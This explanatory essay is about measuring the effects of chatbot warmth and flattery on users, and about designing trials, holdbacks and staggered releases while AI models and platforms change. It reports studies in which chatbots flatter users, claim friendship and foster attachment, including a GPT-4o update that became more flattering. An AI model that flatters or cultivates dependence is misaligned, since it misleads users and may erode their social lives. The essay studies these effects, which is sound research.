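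Suppose a developer's new release scores half a point higher than the median 2025 model. In the researchers' tests of the vector, Llama's score rose by about 2.4 points for each unit of the multiplier, so half a point corresponds to an increase of 0.21 in the multiplier. That makes the new release equivalent to a multiplier of 0.49.

The next step is to compare the trial's outcomes at multipliers of 0.28 and 0.49. Assuming a linear relationship gives a rough estimate of the difference. The friendlier groups had an average multiplier of 0.75 and the more distant groups −0.75, so the differences in the table above correspond to 1.5 units. Dividing them by 1.5 gives the effect per unit, and multiplying that by 0.21, the difference between 0.28 and 0.49, gives the prediction.

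| Outcome | Difference in the trial | Per unit of multiplier | Predicted change for the new release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | 6.0 points | 4.0 | 0.8 points |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 points | 6.9 | 1.4 points |
| Seeking AI company in future | 5.8 points | 3.9 | 0.8 points |
| Emotional health | −0.02 standard deviations | −0.01 | about zero |

So the developer should expect slightly more attachment and no visible change in emotional health after a month. A change of 0.8 points on a 100-point scale is tiny for one person, but if the prediction is right, it might matter in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

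A straight line doesn't show that attachment peaks at a relationship-seeking score of 0.5 and then falls. If scores rose for a year at the average rate, the typical model would move from 0.28 to about 0.68, past the peak. Attachment might then be no higher than at the start, even though the model was more relationship-seeking. According to the curve, a developer who then lowered the score to 0.5 would increase attachment. To reduce it reliably, the developer would have to go well below the peak.

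The same scale could also make an exposure history easier to analyse. Someone who spent 12 weeks with a version at 0.28 and 14 weeks with one at 0.49 had an average dose of 0.39, so researchers could compare that person with others who had used quite different versions. But with a bent curve, the effect of the average dose may differ from the average effect of the separate doses. No participant switched strengths, so the trial can't show whether someone used to a warm model reacts badly to a cooler one.

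These predictions depend on several assumptions:

- A given score has the same effect on people whichever model earns it.
- GPT-4.1's scores capture the behaviour that affected the participants.
- Short scheduled conversations resemble ordinary use.
- The new release differs from older ones only in relationship-seeking.
- The effects after a month indicate the effects after many months.

### How far the assumptions hold

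Llama-3.1-70B is a 2024 model, and Kirk and colleagues describe it as far smaller than the most advanced systems. People may have disliked it at full strength because its warmth seemed clumsy. The calibration ratings make garbled replies an unlikely explanation, but a coherent reply can still sound false. If a more capable model can be very friendly without sounding false, the peak could move from 0.5 towards 1, and the prediction for a model at 0.68 would be wrong in direction as well as size. Two models can also get the same score in different ways, one by joking and the other by claiming to have had a childhood.

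Human raters checked the scale for steered Llama but not for the 100 other models, so those models' places on it depend entirely on the judge, GPT-4.1. Each model gave only one reply to each prompt, through an API, so its score may not describe the version people use, as the ChatGPT audit found with GPT-4o. Once OpenAI shuts down the GPT-4.1 snapshot, anyone scoring a new release will need another judge and will have to rescore steered Llama with it.

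Even a perfect judge would measure only what the model writes. In a talk on the AI Security Institute's work, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen argued that measuring a system's effect on people requires trials with people. Kirk and colleagues combine the score with a trial, so the remaining question is how much the relation between the score and the trial's results changes from one model to the next.

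The trial's fixed schedule probably removed one of the main ways a friendly model could do harm. A friendly model may lead people to talk for longer, as the expressive voice did in the MIT and OpenAI trial, and the extra time may replace time with other people. Participants here had less than an hour a week with the chatbot, however friendly it was. They were also paid to return, and Kirk and colleagues say it is unclear whether ordinary users would stay with a more distant model long enough to warm to it. The lack of an effect on wellbeing is therefore weak evidence about someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night.

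The vector changed sycophancy as well as relationship-seeking. Llama's score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9 per cent at a multiplier of −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at 1.5. Some of the attachment that Kirk and colleagues attribute to relationship-seeking may therefore be a response to flattery. A developer who cuts flattery but keeps the warmth, as OpenAI might try to do, would produce a combination that nobody in the trial experienced.

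Extending the results beyond a month is the least secure step. If the appeal of the friendlier models kept falling at the same rate, their remaining 4-point advantage would be gone after about 12 more sessions, and people would then begin to prefer the more distant models. But habituation often slows down, so the advantage might as easily settle at 3 points. The trend in attachment is even harder to extend because of the jump in the final week. To learn how people are doing in the 26th week, researchers would have to measure them then or find an earlier signal that predicts it.

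### A follow-up trial on a newer model

Checking the prediction by comparing two successive releases would require a trial with about 17,000 people in each group. The published confidence intervals imply that people's scores for separation distress have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and the trial would need to reliably detect a difference of 0.8 points.

Testing a much larger change in friendliness on a newer model with downloadable weights would be more practical. The researchers would train a new vector and choose a friendly and a distant strength that people and the judge score the same as Llama's. They would then predict that the newer model should produce the same 6-point gap in separation distress before rerunning the four-week trial.

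The result would still be difficult to compare with the one from 2025. If the new trial were the same size as the old one, a difference between their results would be reliably detectable only above about 5.5 points, so the gap would have to almost vanish or almost double. People's attitudes to chatbots may also have changed since 2025, with or without a new model.

Running both models at the same time would control for the change in attitudes. Anyone can still download Llama-3.1-70B, so a team could randomly assign people to the old or the new model and to the friendly or the distant manner. Detecting whether the 6-point gap had halved would take about 2,600 people in each of the four groups, or more than 10,000 in total. Gausen described a persuasion study by the institute with 77,000 participants, so a trial of this size may be possible, though a month of daily sessions is a lot to ask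 of each person.

If the gap were about the same in both models, developers would have some reason to use the score for similar models. If it were much larger in one model than in the other, they would need new trials when the underlying model changes. Adding a group at full strength could show whether the peak had moved. Letting some participants use the chatbot as much as they liked, and following them for 26 weeks, would deal with the schedule and the short outcome window, but both models would have to stay unchanged for that long.

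### A three-week trial of flattery

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested flattery directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They recruited 1,400 US adults, matched to the census, and analysed data from 1,364. They randomly assigned each person to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks, each on a personal subject such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations where the user might be acting unwisely, because empty agreement is most likely to do harm there.

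All three chatbots used the same GPT-4o snapshot from November 2024, with different instructions. GPT-4o tends to flatter even when it isn't instructed to, so a language model then removed any remaining praise or agreement from the neutral chatbot's replies. The snapshot remained available through the API, so the team could run its experiments between January and April 2026 even as OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

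People who used the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). All the chatbot groups preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker with the flattering chatbot. People also felt almost as well understood by the flattering chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 for the neutral chatbot.

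They did not spend less time with others, and their emotional wellbeing was no different. Three of the four preregistered main outcomes also showed no significant difference: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and rating oneself above average. The result for social satisfaction came from an exploratory measure. Its *p*-value, adjusted for multiple comparisons, was 0.022, and the one for the weaker preference was 0.034. Both are well above the 0.005 threshold that the guidelines for AI trials recommend. Both results need to be replicated before anyone bases a policy on them.

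Still, the outcome was well chosen. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), a paper on how to judge whether AI makes lives better, identifies this trial as one of the few to examine social relationships, and argues that questionnaires about loneliness can miss a gradual loss of social skills. Someone may see their friends as often as before and not feel lonely, yet find the conversations harder.

The trial can't show whether a flattering chatbot makes people less satisfied than having no chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about social satisfaction in weekly surveys, but the group without a chatbot answered only at the start and the end. The difference of 0.19 points could mean that flattery lowered satisfaction, that neutral conversations raised it, or both. This hardly matters to a developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot, but it does matter to a parent deciding whether a child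 should use one.

In another of the team's experiments, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely to say it understood them best than to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting people choose a chatbot's personality would therefore do little to reduce exposure to flattery. It would also make the effects of flattery harder to study in ordinary usage records, because people who choose a flattering chatbot may differ from those who don't.

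Participants' sense of being understood fell from week to week in Kirk and colleagues' trial, and faster with friendlier models, but it rose in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, and faster with the flattering chatbot. The difference could come from the behaviour, since agreement may lose its appeal more slowly than claims of friendship. It could equally come from the model, the country, the topics or how the researchers asked the question. A developer who treated both behaviours as a single property, "warmth", would not know whether to expect the feeling to grow or fade.

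Ibrahim and colleagues did not score other models for flattery, so their result can't yet be used to predict the effect of a new release. Someone could score the three chatbots and the new release with the same rubric, as long as OpenAI keeps the GPT-4o snapshot available. The ChatGPT audit found less flattery in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o, but it used a different rubric, so nobody can say where GPT-5 would fall between the flattering chatbot and the neutral one, or how much of the 0.19-point difference its users would avoid.

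## Testing a principle while the product changes

Kirk and colleagues kept one model fixed for their whole trial, which made the result easy to interpret but tied it to a model that was already old. Mohr, Schueller and colleagues (2015), in *Trials of Intervention Principles*, proposed letting the product change during a randomised trial and treating the trial as a test of the idea behind it. They wrote about apps, websites and sensors that help people change their behaviour, for example to exercise more or manage depression. Even before large language models, an app was often out of date by the time its trial ended.

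### Why they opposed freezing the product

Drug trials can keep the treatment fixed because nobody expects a pill to change from month to month. Psychologists later copied the method by giving therapists manuals and checking that they followed them. Mohr and colleagues thought keeping the treatment fixed made less sense for software.

Trials take a long time because they need many participants, and recruiting them is slow. The effort is worthwhile if people will use the tested product for years, but an app usually needs revision before anyone can offer it more widely, because phones and users' expectations have changed.

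They gave more weight to the other reason, which is that a full trial uncovers faults that small pilot studies miss. If researchers freeze the app, they must keep giving participants a version they know is defective. The trial is then more likely to fail, and the researchers may learn little from the failure beyond the defect.

That leaves researchers with three unattractive choices. They can keep the frozen version while it becomes less relevant. They can improve it without reporting the changes, which makes the published literature unreliable. Or they can improve it and report the changes, and readers will ask what the trial tested.

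Mohr and colleagues chose the third option and tried to answer the readers' question. Their trial tests a principle, which they define as a set of rules for how a product puts behavioural strategies into practice and how using the product leads to an outcome. One example is "Setting goals, tracking activity and getting feedback on a phone make people exercise more", which several versions of an app can apply.

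### The principle statement

Before the trial begins, the researchers write down what will stay the same. Mohr and colleagues divide a product into five parts for this purpose.

| Part | Example in an exercise app | Can it change during the trial? |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | more exercise | no |
| Behavioural strategies | goals, tracking, feedback | usually not |
| Elements (what users get) | activity log, reminders | only if outside the principle |
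| Characteristics (the form it takes) | typed or automatic entry | only if outside the principle |
| Workflow (when it appears) | a reminder each evening | only if outside the principle |

The researchers also measure the main outcome the same way throughout. The principle statement combines these parts in one sentence: the trial tests an application that supports users in certain strategies, delivered in certain ways, to achieve a certain aim.

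Their example is MyFitnessPal, an app for recording meals and exercise. Its principle might have been that goal setting, self-monitoring and feedback, delivered through logging and charts, help people lose weight and become more active. Letting users scan a barcode instead of typing in a food would be consistent with that principle, because it only makes logging easier. Adding a social network probably would not be consistent with it. Users might then lose weight because friends were watching or giving advice, and researchers could no longer attribute the weight loss to the original strategies.

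If the principle is stated in great detail, developers can change almost nothing during the trial, so it is close to a trial of a frozen app. A principle as vague as "Software can improve mental health" would still apply after nearly any update, but confirming it wouldn't help a developer decide what to build.

### Deciding on a change and recording it

Developers usually want to change an app because people use it less than hoped or in the wrong way. Mohr and colleagues advise researchers to write down in advance how much they expect people to use each part. Otherwise, researchers will judge the usage figures against expectations they formed after seeing the figures.

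For every proposed change, the team should ask whether it alters the principle statement, what would count as success, and whether success would create another explanation for the trial's result. It should also ask how useful the findings will be if the app stays the same. Mohr and colleagues want people outside the core team to take part, since those who work on the app every day may overlook problems. They also suggest hiding the control group's results from whoever decides on changes, so that a developer could see how app users are doing without knowing whether the trial is succeeding.

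The team should collect small improvements into numbered versions and publish the changes with the reasons for them. If a change threatens the comparison, the team may be able to give the control group the same thing. For instance, if the team adds motivational messages to the app, it could send similar messages to the control group so that the messages can't explain a difference between the groups.

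Even sensible improvements can backfire. Reminders may attract people who soon leave again, which lowers the share who stay. A leaderboard may motivate some users and discourage others. The average could then stay the same while individual results vary more, making a real effect harder to detect.

Mohr and colleagues also warn that individually harmless changes can together undermine the trial, so they want each proposed change compared with the first version as well as the latest one. For example, if a team accepts any new version of a chatbot that scores within half a point of the last one on a 10-point friendliness scale, six updates could move the score by three points. That is most of the gap between the friendlier and the more distant chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

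### What the versions can reveal

In the analysis, each version is a possible moderator, something that makes the effect larger or smaller. If researchers ignore the versions, they get an average effect across them. An app that helped by 0.2 standard deviations before an update and 0.4 after it would appear to help by about 0.3 if equal numbers of people used each version, although neither version had that effect.

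Mohr and colleagues sketch a model for a sequence of small trials, each comparing the current version with a control group. In simplified notation, the expected outcome is

*Y* = μ + *Z* × β × *q* × *u*

Here μ is the average outcome in the control group, and *Z* is 1 for people given the app and 0 for the others. The effect of the best version on someone who uses it fully is β. On a scale from 0 to 1, *q* measures how close the current version comes to the best one, and *u* measures how fully the person uses the app. If β is 0.4, *u* is 1 and *q* is 0.5, the app improves the outcome by 0.2. An update that raises *q* to 0.75 increases the effect to 0.3.

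The model usefully distinguishes a better app from a more popular one, but it needs work. The formula Mohr and colleagues give for *u* equals one half for someone who has never used the app, so it assigns that person half the benefit. They present the model as an illustration that researchers would have to refine.

When versions are compared, people who join later may again differ from those who join earlier. Mohr and colleagues recommend checking and adjusting for this. They also suggest that a team that can't decide between two designs randomly assign people in the app group to one or the other and accept very weak evidence, a *p*-value below 0.50, because the choice affects only that trial.

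That is a reasonable way to choose between two menus, but it would be risky for language models because the quickest measure is how much people use each model, and they may use the more flattering one more.

### Six months with Mindsurf

*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a trial in Mexico that shows how these ideas apply to an AI product. The trial tested Mindsurf, an app based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and do more of what improves their mood. The app has a mood diary, guided exercises, self-assessments and an AI agent that talks with users and directs them to exercises.

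The researchers recruited 1,964 women through Facebook and Instagram in April and May 2025. All were between 18 and 50, had at least mild symptoms of anxiety or depression, and had household incomes below a set limit. A randomly chosen half received the app free, and the others had to wait six months for it. The researchers surveyed participants after one, two and six months, and each week asked them over WhatsApp to choose a happy, neutral or sad face.

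Mental health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety, stress and wellbeing, improved by an average of 0.29 standard deviations across the three surveys. The improvement was 0.31 after one month, 0.32 after two and 0.25 after six, a decline small enough to be due to chance. The table gives other results, averaged over the surveys that measured them.

| Outcome | Women offered the app, compared with the control group |
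|---|---|
| At least moderate depression | 50% against 62% |
| At least moderate anxiety | 34% against 43% |
| Severe depression | 2.7 percentage points lower, from 10% |
| Loneliness | 0.20 standard deviations lower |
| Sleep | 10 minutes more a night |
| Days of work missed | 0.08 fewer a week |
| In work | 3.1 percentage points higher, from 50% |
| Saw a therapist in the past month | 5.2 percentage points higher, from 15% |
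| Counting and reaction tasks | no significant difference |

Severe anxiety also became less common, so there was no sign that the app made a noticeable share of users much worse. A trial of this size could still have missed a rare harm, and the researchers could not read the conversations.

The women reported nearly all these outcomes themselves, and those with the app knew they had it. Angelucci and colleagues tested whether participants were telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. At the end, the researchers told a random fifth of respondents that they expected the app to help, then repeated some of the questions. These women did not report better mental health as a result.

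The loneliness result is in the opposite direction from that of the withdrawal experiment, in which people became slightly less lonely after giving up AI. The two results are compatible. Mindsurf's users were distressed women who were given a tool designed to teach coping skills, and most used it briefly. The people in the withdrawal experiment used ChatGPT daily, mainly for work. Neither result supports a general claim about AI and loneliness.

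The control group had no app, so the trial evaluates Mindsurf as a package and can't separate the effect of the AI agent from the effects of the exercises or the diary. To learn whether the agent was worth keeping, a developer would need a third group with everything except the agent.

### Benefits that outlasted use

In the first week, 82 per cent of the women offered the app used it. That fell to 36 per cent by week 8 and 10 per cent by week 26. A developer following Mohr and colleagues' advice might have treated the decline as a flaw and changed the app to keep people using it.

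The trial gives good reason to doubt that this would have helped. After three months, a second random draw gave half the app group another three months of full access, while the rest kept only the mood diary. The women with longer access spent 39 per cent more time on the app in total (242 minutes against 174), but their mental health at six months was no better. The estimated difference was −0.03 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval about −0.16 to 0.10). Longer access might have had a small benefit, but most of the gain clearly did not depend on it.

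Angelucci and colleagues think the women learned skills early and kept using them. At six months, those offered the app did more breathing exercises, kept more regular sleep routines and set boundaries with others more often. These habits may not have caused the improvement, since feeling better also makes it easier to keep up a routine. Either way, app use was a poor early signal of benefit for this app. Mohr and colleagues acknowledged that use doesn't always match outcomes, yet their procedure relies heavily on use because those data are available so soon.

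The second draw also helps to attribute the effect to particular versions of the AI agent. Women whose full access ended after three months lost the agent in July or August 2025, and in their last survey they were still 0.26 standard deviations better off than the control group. Later changes to the agent could not have caused that, because these women no longer had it. The effect at six months must have carried over from the versions of the first three months, or from what the women did afterwards because of them, such as seeing a therapist.

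### Whether the app changed during the trial

Angelucci and colleagues do not name the language model behind the agent or report whether the model or the rest of the app changed between April and December 2025. They mention the cost of "API usage", which suggests that Mindsurf pays another company for its model. If so, that company may have had its own schedule for updates.

Mindsurf appears to revise its product regularly. Angelucci and colleagues note that staff review samples of conversations and use the errors they find to improve the detection of users at risk. Grecia Reynoso, Mindsurf's chief executive, said in an interview for El Cronista's *Psicología 2.0* that users rate the agent's recommendations and that the company feeds those ratings back into the system to correct errors. The App Store listed the download at 178 megabytes in June 2024, and the listed size was 233.6 megabytes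 in March 2026, so the software changed in between. By June 2026 Mindsurf had published another update, with improvements to exercises, categories and stability. None of this evidence establishes that the product changed during the trial.

General-purpose models changed in that period. OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 and released GPT-5.1 on 12 November, according to eMHIC's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Improve Handling of Sensitive Mental Health Conversations*. Nobody has shown that either change reached Mindsurf. Even if one did, it came after half the app group had lost access to the agent.

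The random assignment is valid whether or not the app changed. Women offered Mindsurf did better than women who were not, and no update could have created that difference unless the app itself was helping. But without a record of any changes, researchers can't compare versions or confidently claim that today's Mindsurf would have the same effect.

Dates alone would not have been enough for such a comparison, because the researchers recruited everyone within about two months. An update in August would have reached all the users three or four months after they started, when most had already stopped using the app. A smaller effect after the update could have come from the new version or from fading interest. Researchers could tell these causes apart by recruiting over a longer period or by giving the update to a random half of users.

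The trial would also have been too small to detect most differences between versions. If half the women had used one version and half another, the two effects would have had to differ by about 0.21 standard deviations to be reliably detected, judging by the trial's standard error at one month (0.038). The app would have had to improve mental health by roughly 0.2 standard deviations in one version and 0.4 in the other.

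### Two updates tested against a principle

Angelucci and colleagues did not write a principle statement, but their description of the app allows one in the form that Mohr and colleagues recommend:

*The trial tests an application that supports users in questioning unhelpful thoughts, planning activities that improve their mood and practising coping skills, delivered through guided exercises and a conversational agent that draws on reviewed CBT material, to reduce depression, anxiety and stress and improve wellbeing.*

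Under the statement, the company can change menus, colours, the length of replies and the model behind the agent. It cannot drop the exercises, let the agent give advice from outside the reviewed material, or add a new way of making people feel better.

Suppose the company considers two updates. The first replaces the agent's language model with a newer one and keeps the instructions and reviewed material. The second has the agent message users every night, ask about their day, remember the answers and say it looks forward to hearing from them.

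| Question | New language model | Nightly companion |
|---|---|---|
| Does it alter the principle? | no, if the agent still teaches the same skills | yes, it adds companionship |
| What counts as success? | the same skills, with fewer poor replies | more people using the app each night |
| Would success create another explanation? | only if the new model is also warmer or more flattering | yes, users may feel better because they have company |
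| What happens without it? | the supplier may withdraw the old model | use keeps falling, perhaps harmlessly |

The second update fails even if users love it. A trial that included it could still show that Mindsurf helps people, but not that CBT skills were the reason. The company would have to test companionship separately, preferably for long enough to show whether users become dependent on it.

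The company accepts the first update only after checking it against the model it replaces. It could give both models the same few hundred test conversations and have clinicians mark which skills each reply teaches, without knowing which model wrote it. It would also score the replies for warmth, flattery and safety, and set the largest acceptable differences before looking at the results. The comparison should include the model from the first day of the trial, so the company has to save replies from that model while the model is still available.

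### Is a new language model a minor change?

Mohr and colleagues expected most changes to be minor and infrequent, partly because large ones were expensive. In 2015, a developer who wanted an app to teach a different skill had to write new lessons and program new screens. Today, a developer who gets its model from a supplier can replace it by editing a name in the code, which may change every reply the agent gives. Sometimes the supplier replaces the model without the developer doing anything.

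The five-part scheme also assumes that the parts are separate enough to change one at a time. In an AI agent, the model helps determine almost all of them, including which skill to suggest and when, how to explain it, and whether to recommend an exercise at all. Replacing the model is more like switching to a new therapist who uses the same manual than like adding a barcode scanner.

A model can change considerably while keeping the same name. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that one update to GPT-5 had cut replies that fell short of its standards in difficult mental-health conversations by 65 per cent. This is the company's own measure, and such conversations are rare, but they are the ones a mental-health app most needs to get right.

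A new model does not fit what Mohr and colleagues expected, so a team should treat it as a major change until tests show otherwise. Their method can still work. Researchers accept trials of CBT with many different therapists because they check that each one delivers CBT. A team can similarly check samples of an AI agent's conversations throughout the trial. If the skills remain and the new model has changed nothing else important, the trial is still testing the same principle.

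### Changes agreed in advance with a regulator

Medical device regulators have a similar difficulty, because they authorise the device a maker submits and the maker may later want to change it. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022, Congress created an exception called a predetermined change control plan.

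The maker submits the plan with the device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on devices that use AI, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks, including their combined effect. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the agreed procedure and the device keeps its intended use.

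A principle statement lists what must stay the same and allows any other change, whereas a change control plan allows only the changes it lists. Mohr and colleagues designed their procedure for changes that nobody foresaw, which a change control plan can't cover. The maker of an AI agent could plan to retrain its model on new conversations and specify the tests the model must pass, but would find it much harder to describe in advance a model that its supplier has not yet built.

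The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA had not yet authorised any. It asked the committee to consider a hypothetical language-model therapist for adults with depression, first on prescription and then in riskier forms, such as one sold without a prescription. The committee only advises the FDA, so its discussion did not set rules for such products.

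General-purpose assistants mostly fall outside this system. The FDA decides whether a product is a medical device based on what its maker intends it to do, so a chatbot that isn't offered to diagnose or treat a condition generally doesn't count as one, even if many people use it as a therapist. A small company that markets an AI treatment for depression may therefore need FDA permission to change its model, while OpenAI can change ChatGPT's default model for hundreds of millions of people without it.

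### When freezing is the better choice

Testing a frozen product gives a clear result about a known version. Others can use the same version to try to repeat a benefit, and any harm can be traced to it. A disappointing result is also informative about that version, whereas in a trial of a changing product it could mean either that the principle was wrong or that a bad early version hid its benefit.

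Freezing also limits what researchers can do to help their product succeed. Mohr and colleagues rely on investigators to judge which changes respect the principle, and investigators usually want a positive result. Outside advisers and a published log reduce the temptation, but investigators can still interpret the principle loosely enough to allow whatever seems to work. Mohr and colleagues concede that they can't remove this risk, but they think it is smaller than the risk of continuing with a failing app. That was a fair judgement for apps with broken menus, but it is less obviously right for chatbots, where one update can alter every conversation.

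A freeze can't be absolute, however. If researchers learn during a trial that the agent mishandles suicidal users, they have to correct it or stop the trial. A supplier may also withdraw or alter the model they depend on.

The Mexican trial suggests a way to keep much of the clarity of testing a single version without freezing the product for half a year. Researchers could fix the version for the first 12 weeks, end access, and measure the outcome at 26 weeks. Half of Mindsurf's users followed this schedule, though their version was not fixed. The 26-week result would reflect one known version, which the supplier would have to keep available for only three months per participant. If everyone started within a few weeks of each other, the whole period of use could fit between two major releases.

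This would suit products that teach something people can keep using on their own. It would not show what happens to someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night for a year, because the harm may depend on continued use. A trial of that kind of use has to let it continue, and the researchers must either keep the same version throughout or decide in advance which changes they will accept.

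## A Facebook experiment that ran while the feed was changed

When the comparison group in a trial uses the ordinary version of a product, the company can change what that group gets while the trial is running. Meta did this in 2020, during an experiment on Facebook and Instagram around the US presidential election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) published the results in *Science*, under the title *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*

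About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part in the experiment, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). It ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The researchers randomly assigned some people to a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left the others on the normal feed, where an algorithm decides which posts appear first. Meta's staff worked on the experiment with outside academics, who had the final say over what they published.

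The table gives the main changes in what people saw, as reported in the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*.

| Type of post | Average share of Facebook feeds | Change on Facebook with the chronological feed | Change on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | up 15.2% | up 4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | up 68.8% | up 22.1% |
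| Uncivil | about 3.2% | down 43% | no decrease |

People with the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on the platform. Their political attitudes and knowledge did not differ significantly from those of the other group. Cunningham (2023) calculated that any effect on affective polarisation (dislike of the opposing party compared with one's own) was smaller than 0.03 standard deviations. That figure is based on surveys taken, on average, about six weeks into the experiment.

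### What Meta changed

Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary changes, known as "break-glass" measures, to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argued that readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation.

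Guess and colleagues found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the normal feed than in the chronological one (the same difference as the 68.8 per cent increase in the table, but measured relative to the chronological feed). In a separate set of Facebook data covering the year around the experiment, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent after the election. They concluded that the temporary changes might explain a considerable part of the 40.9 per cent difference.

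A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. It assumes the measures cut untrustworthy content by 24 per cent in the normal feed and did not affect the chronological one. If the measures applied throughout the experiment, the normal feed without them would have had 22 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. If they began on election day, 3 November, it would have had 32 per cent less. In both cases the normal feed's algorithm still reduces untrustworthy content, but by less than Guess and colleagues measured. The calculation is rough partly because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently.

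It also depends on how the measures worked. Demoting a post moves it down a ranked feed but should hardly matter in a feed sorted by time, while deleting a post removes it from both. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63 measures from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. Several demoted posts or news publishers. Meta withdrew some of these in late November or early December and restored them after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, so the "normal" feed probably changed more than once during the three months.

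González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, who included Guess and others from the original team, came to a different view in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (2024). As far as they could tell, the feed's ranking had not changed much, and the emergency measures were mostly content moderation decisions. They dated the most intense period from 9 October to 10 December, about two-thirds of the experiment. The academics among them had asked Meta for more details of the measures but did not get them.

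Guess and colleagues stood by their conclusions. They said in a reply quoted in Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* that their results were "in comparison to the feed-ranking algorithm used by Facebook at the time". Their paper had warned that a different ranking system might give different results. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced them but the researchers had not discussed them widely.

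The reply is correct about what the experiment compared. But to interpret the 40.9 per cent, readers needed to know that Meta had altered this ranking system, and they couldn't learn that from a general warning about other systems. The dispute was still going in late 2025. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) rejected the charge that such projects had let Meta control how they coded their variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* repeated the complaint that none of the original papers had explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

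### What random assignment protected

The comparison between the two groups was fair for those dates. The experiment assigned people to feeds at random, so the measures could not make one group more anxious or more partisan than the other at the start. Both groups also lived through the same election. But if the measures changed the normal feed, they changed one side of the comparison, and the result describes the difference between a chronological feed and the feed Meta was running that autumn. Random assignment could not remove any difference between that feed and the ones people used in July 2020 or the following summer.

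The finding about attitudes is harder to reinterpret. If the measures reduced untrustworthy content only in the normal feed, they widened the gap between the groups, which would make the lack of a significant effect on attitudes more convincing. But Cunningham points out that Facebook had already sharply reduced partisan content by the time of the experiment. In an ordinary month, the normal feed might have been more inflammatory, and leaving it might have changed people more.

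The same problem could arise in a trial that compares a new mental-health chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers would probably keep careful records of their own chatbot, but they would need equally careful records of ChatGPT. An update to ChatGPT during the trial could make the new chatbot look better or worse even if the new chatbot hadn't changed.

### When everyone changes on the same day

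Bagchi and colleagues' estimate of 24 per cent also has a weakness, because it compares views before and after the election. Facebook changed the feed for everyone at about the time that people's interest in the news changed. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that election misinformation may have surged, in which case their estimate may understate how much the measures prevented. David Lazer told Northeastern University that Facebook had changed so many things at once that "we can't really say which one of them mattered".

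Most chatbot releases create the same difficulty. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default for free users on 5 May 2026. Suppose that free users had scored an average of 40 on a 100-point loneliness scale in April and 43 in June. The rise of 3 points is the sum of two unknown numbers:

3 = effect of the new version + effect of everything else that changed between April and June

The new version might have raised loneliness by 3 points and the season might have had no effect. The new version might equally have reduced loneliness by 2 points while the end of the university year raised it by 5. Surveying a million people would make the total of 3 more precise but would not show how much of it came from each cause, because nobody used the old version in June or the new one in April.

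Frequent measurements help only if an effect is immediate. Loneliness that builds up over months would not rise suddenly on the release date, and a gradual rise could have many other causes.

### Keeping some users on the old version

A holdback group supplies the missing comparison. Suppose OpenAI had kept a random share of free users on GPT-5.3 Instant after 5 May, and the averages had been as follows:

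| | April | June |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to the new version | 40 | 43 |
| Kept on the old version | 40 | 42 |

The holdback group's loneliness rose by 2 points without the new version, so those 2 points are due to other changes over that period. The remaining point is the estimated effect of the new version. Meta could have similarly estimated the effect of its emergency measures by keeping a third random group on the September 2020 feed.

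Users have to be assigned to versions at random. The paying users who stayed on GPT-5.3 Instant after the change chose to do so, perhaps because they were attached to it, so comparing them with people who moved on would mix the effect of the version with differences between the two groups.

A staggered release gives everyone the new version, but on different dates. For example, a developer could randomly divide users into three groups and give them the new version in week 0, week 6 and week 12. Just before week 12, the first group has used it for 12 weeks, the second for six and the third not at all, so researchers can compare three amounts of exposure on the same date. From week 12, nobody is left on the old version, so researchers can't use this design to measure the effect of 26 weeks' use against none.

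Developers often release models gradually anyway, but usually too fast or in the wrong order for this purpose. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering reached everyone within two days. GPT-5.5 went first to paying customers, who differ from people who don't pay.

### Four releases in 26 weeks

If a developer keeps one group on the original version for all 26 weeks, it can measure the combined effect of four releases, but not their individual effects. To measure those, the developer can randomly assign users again at each release.

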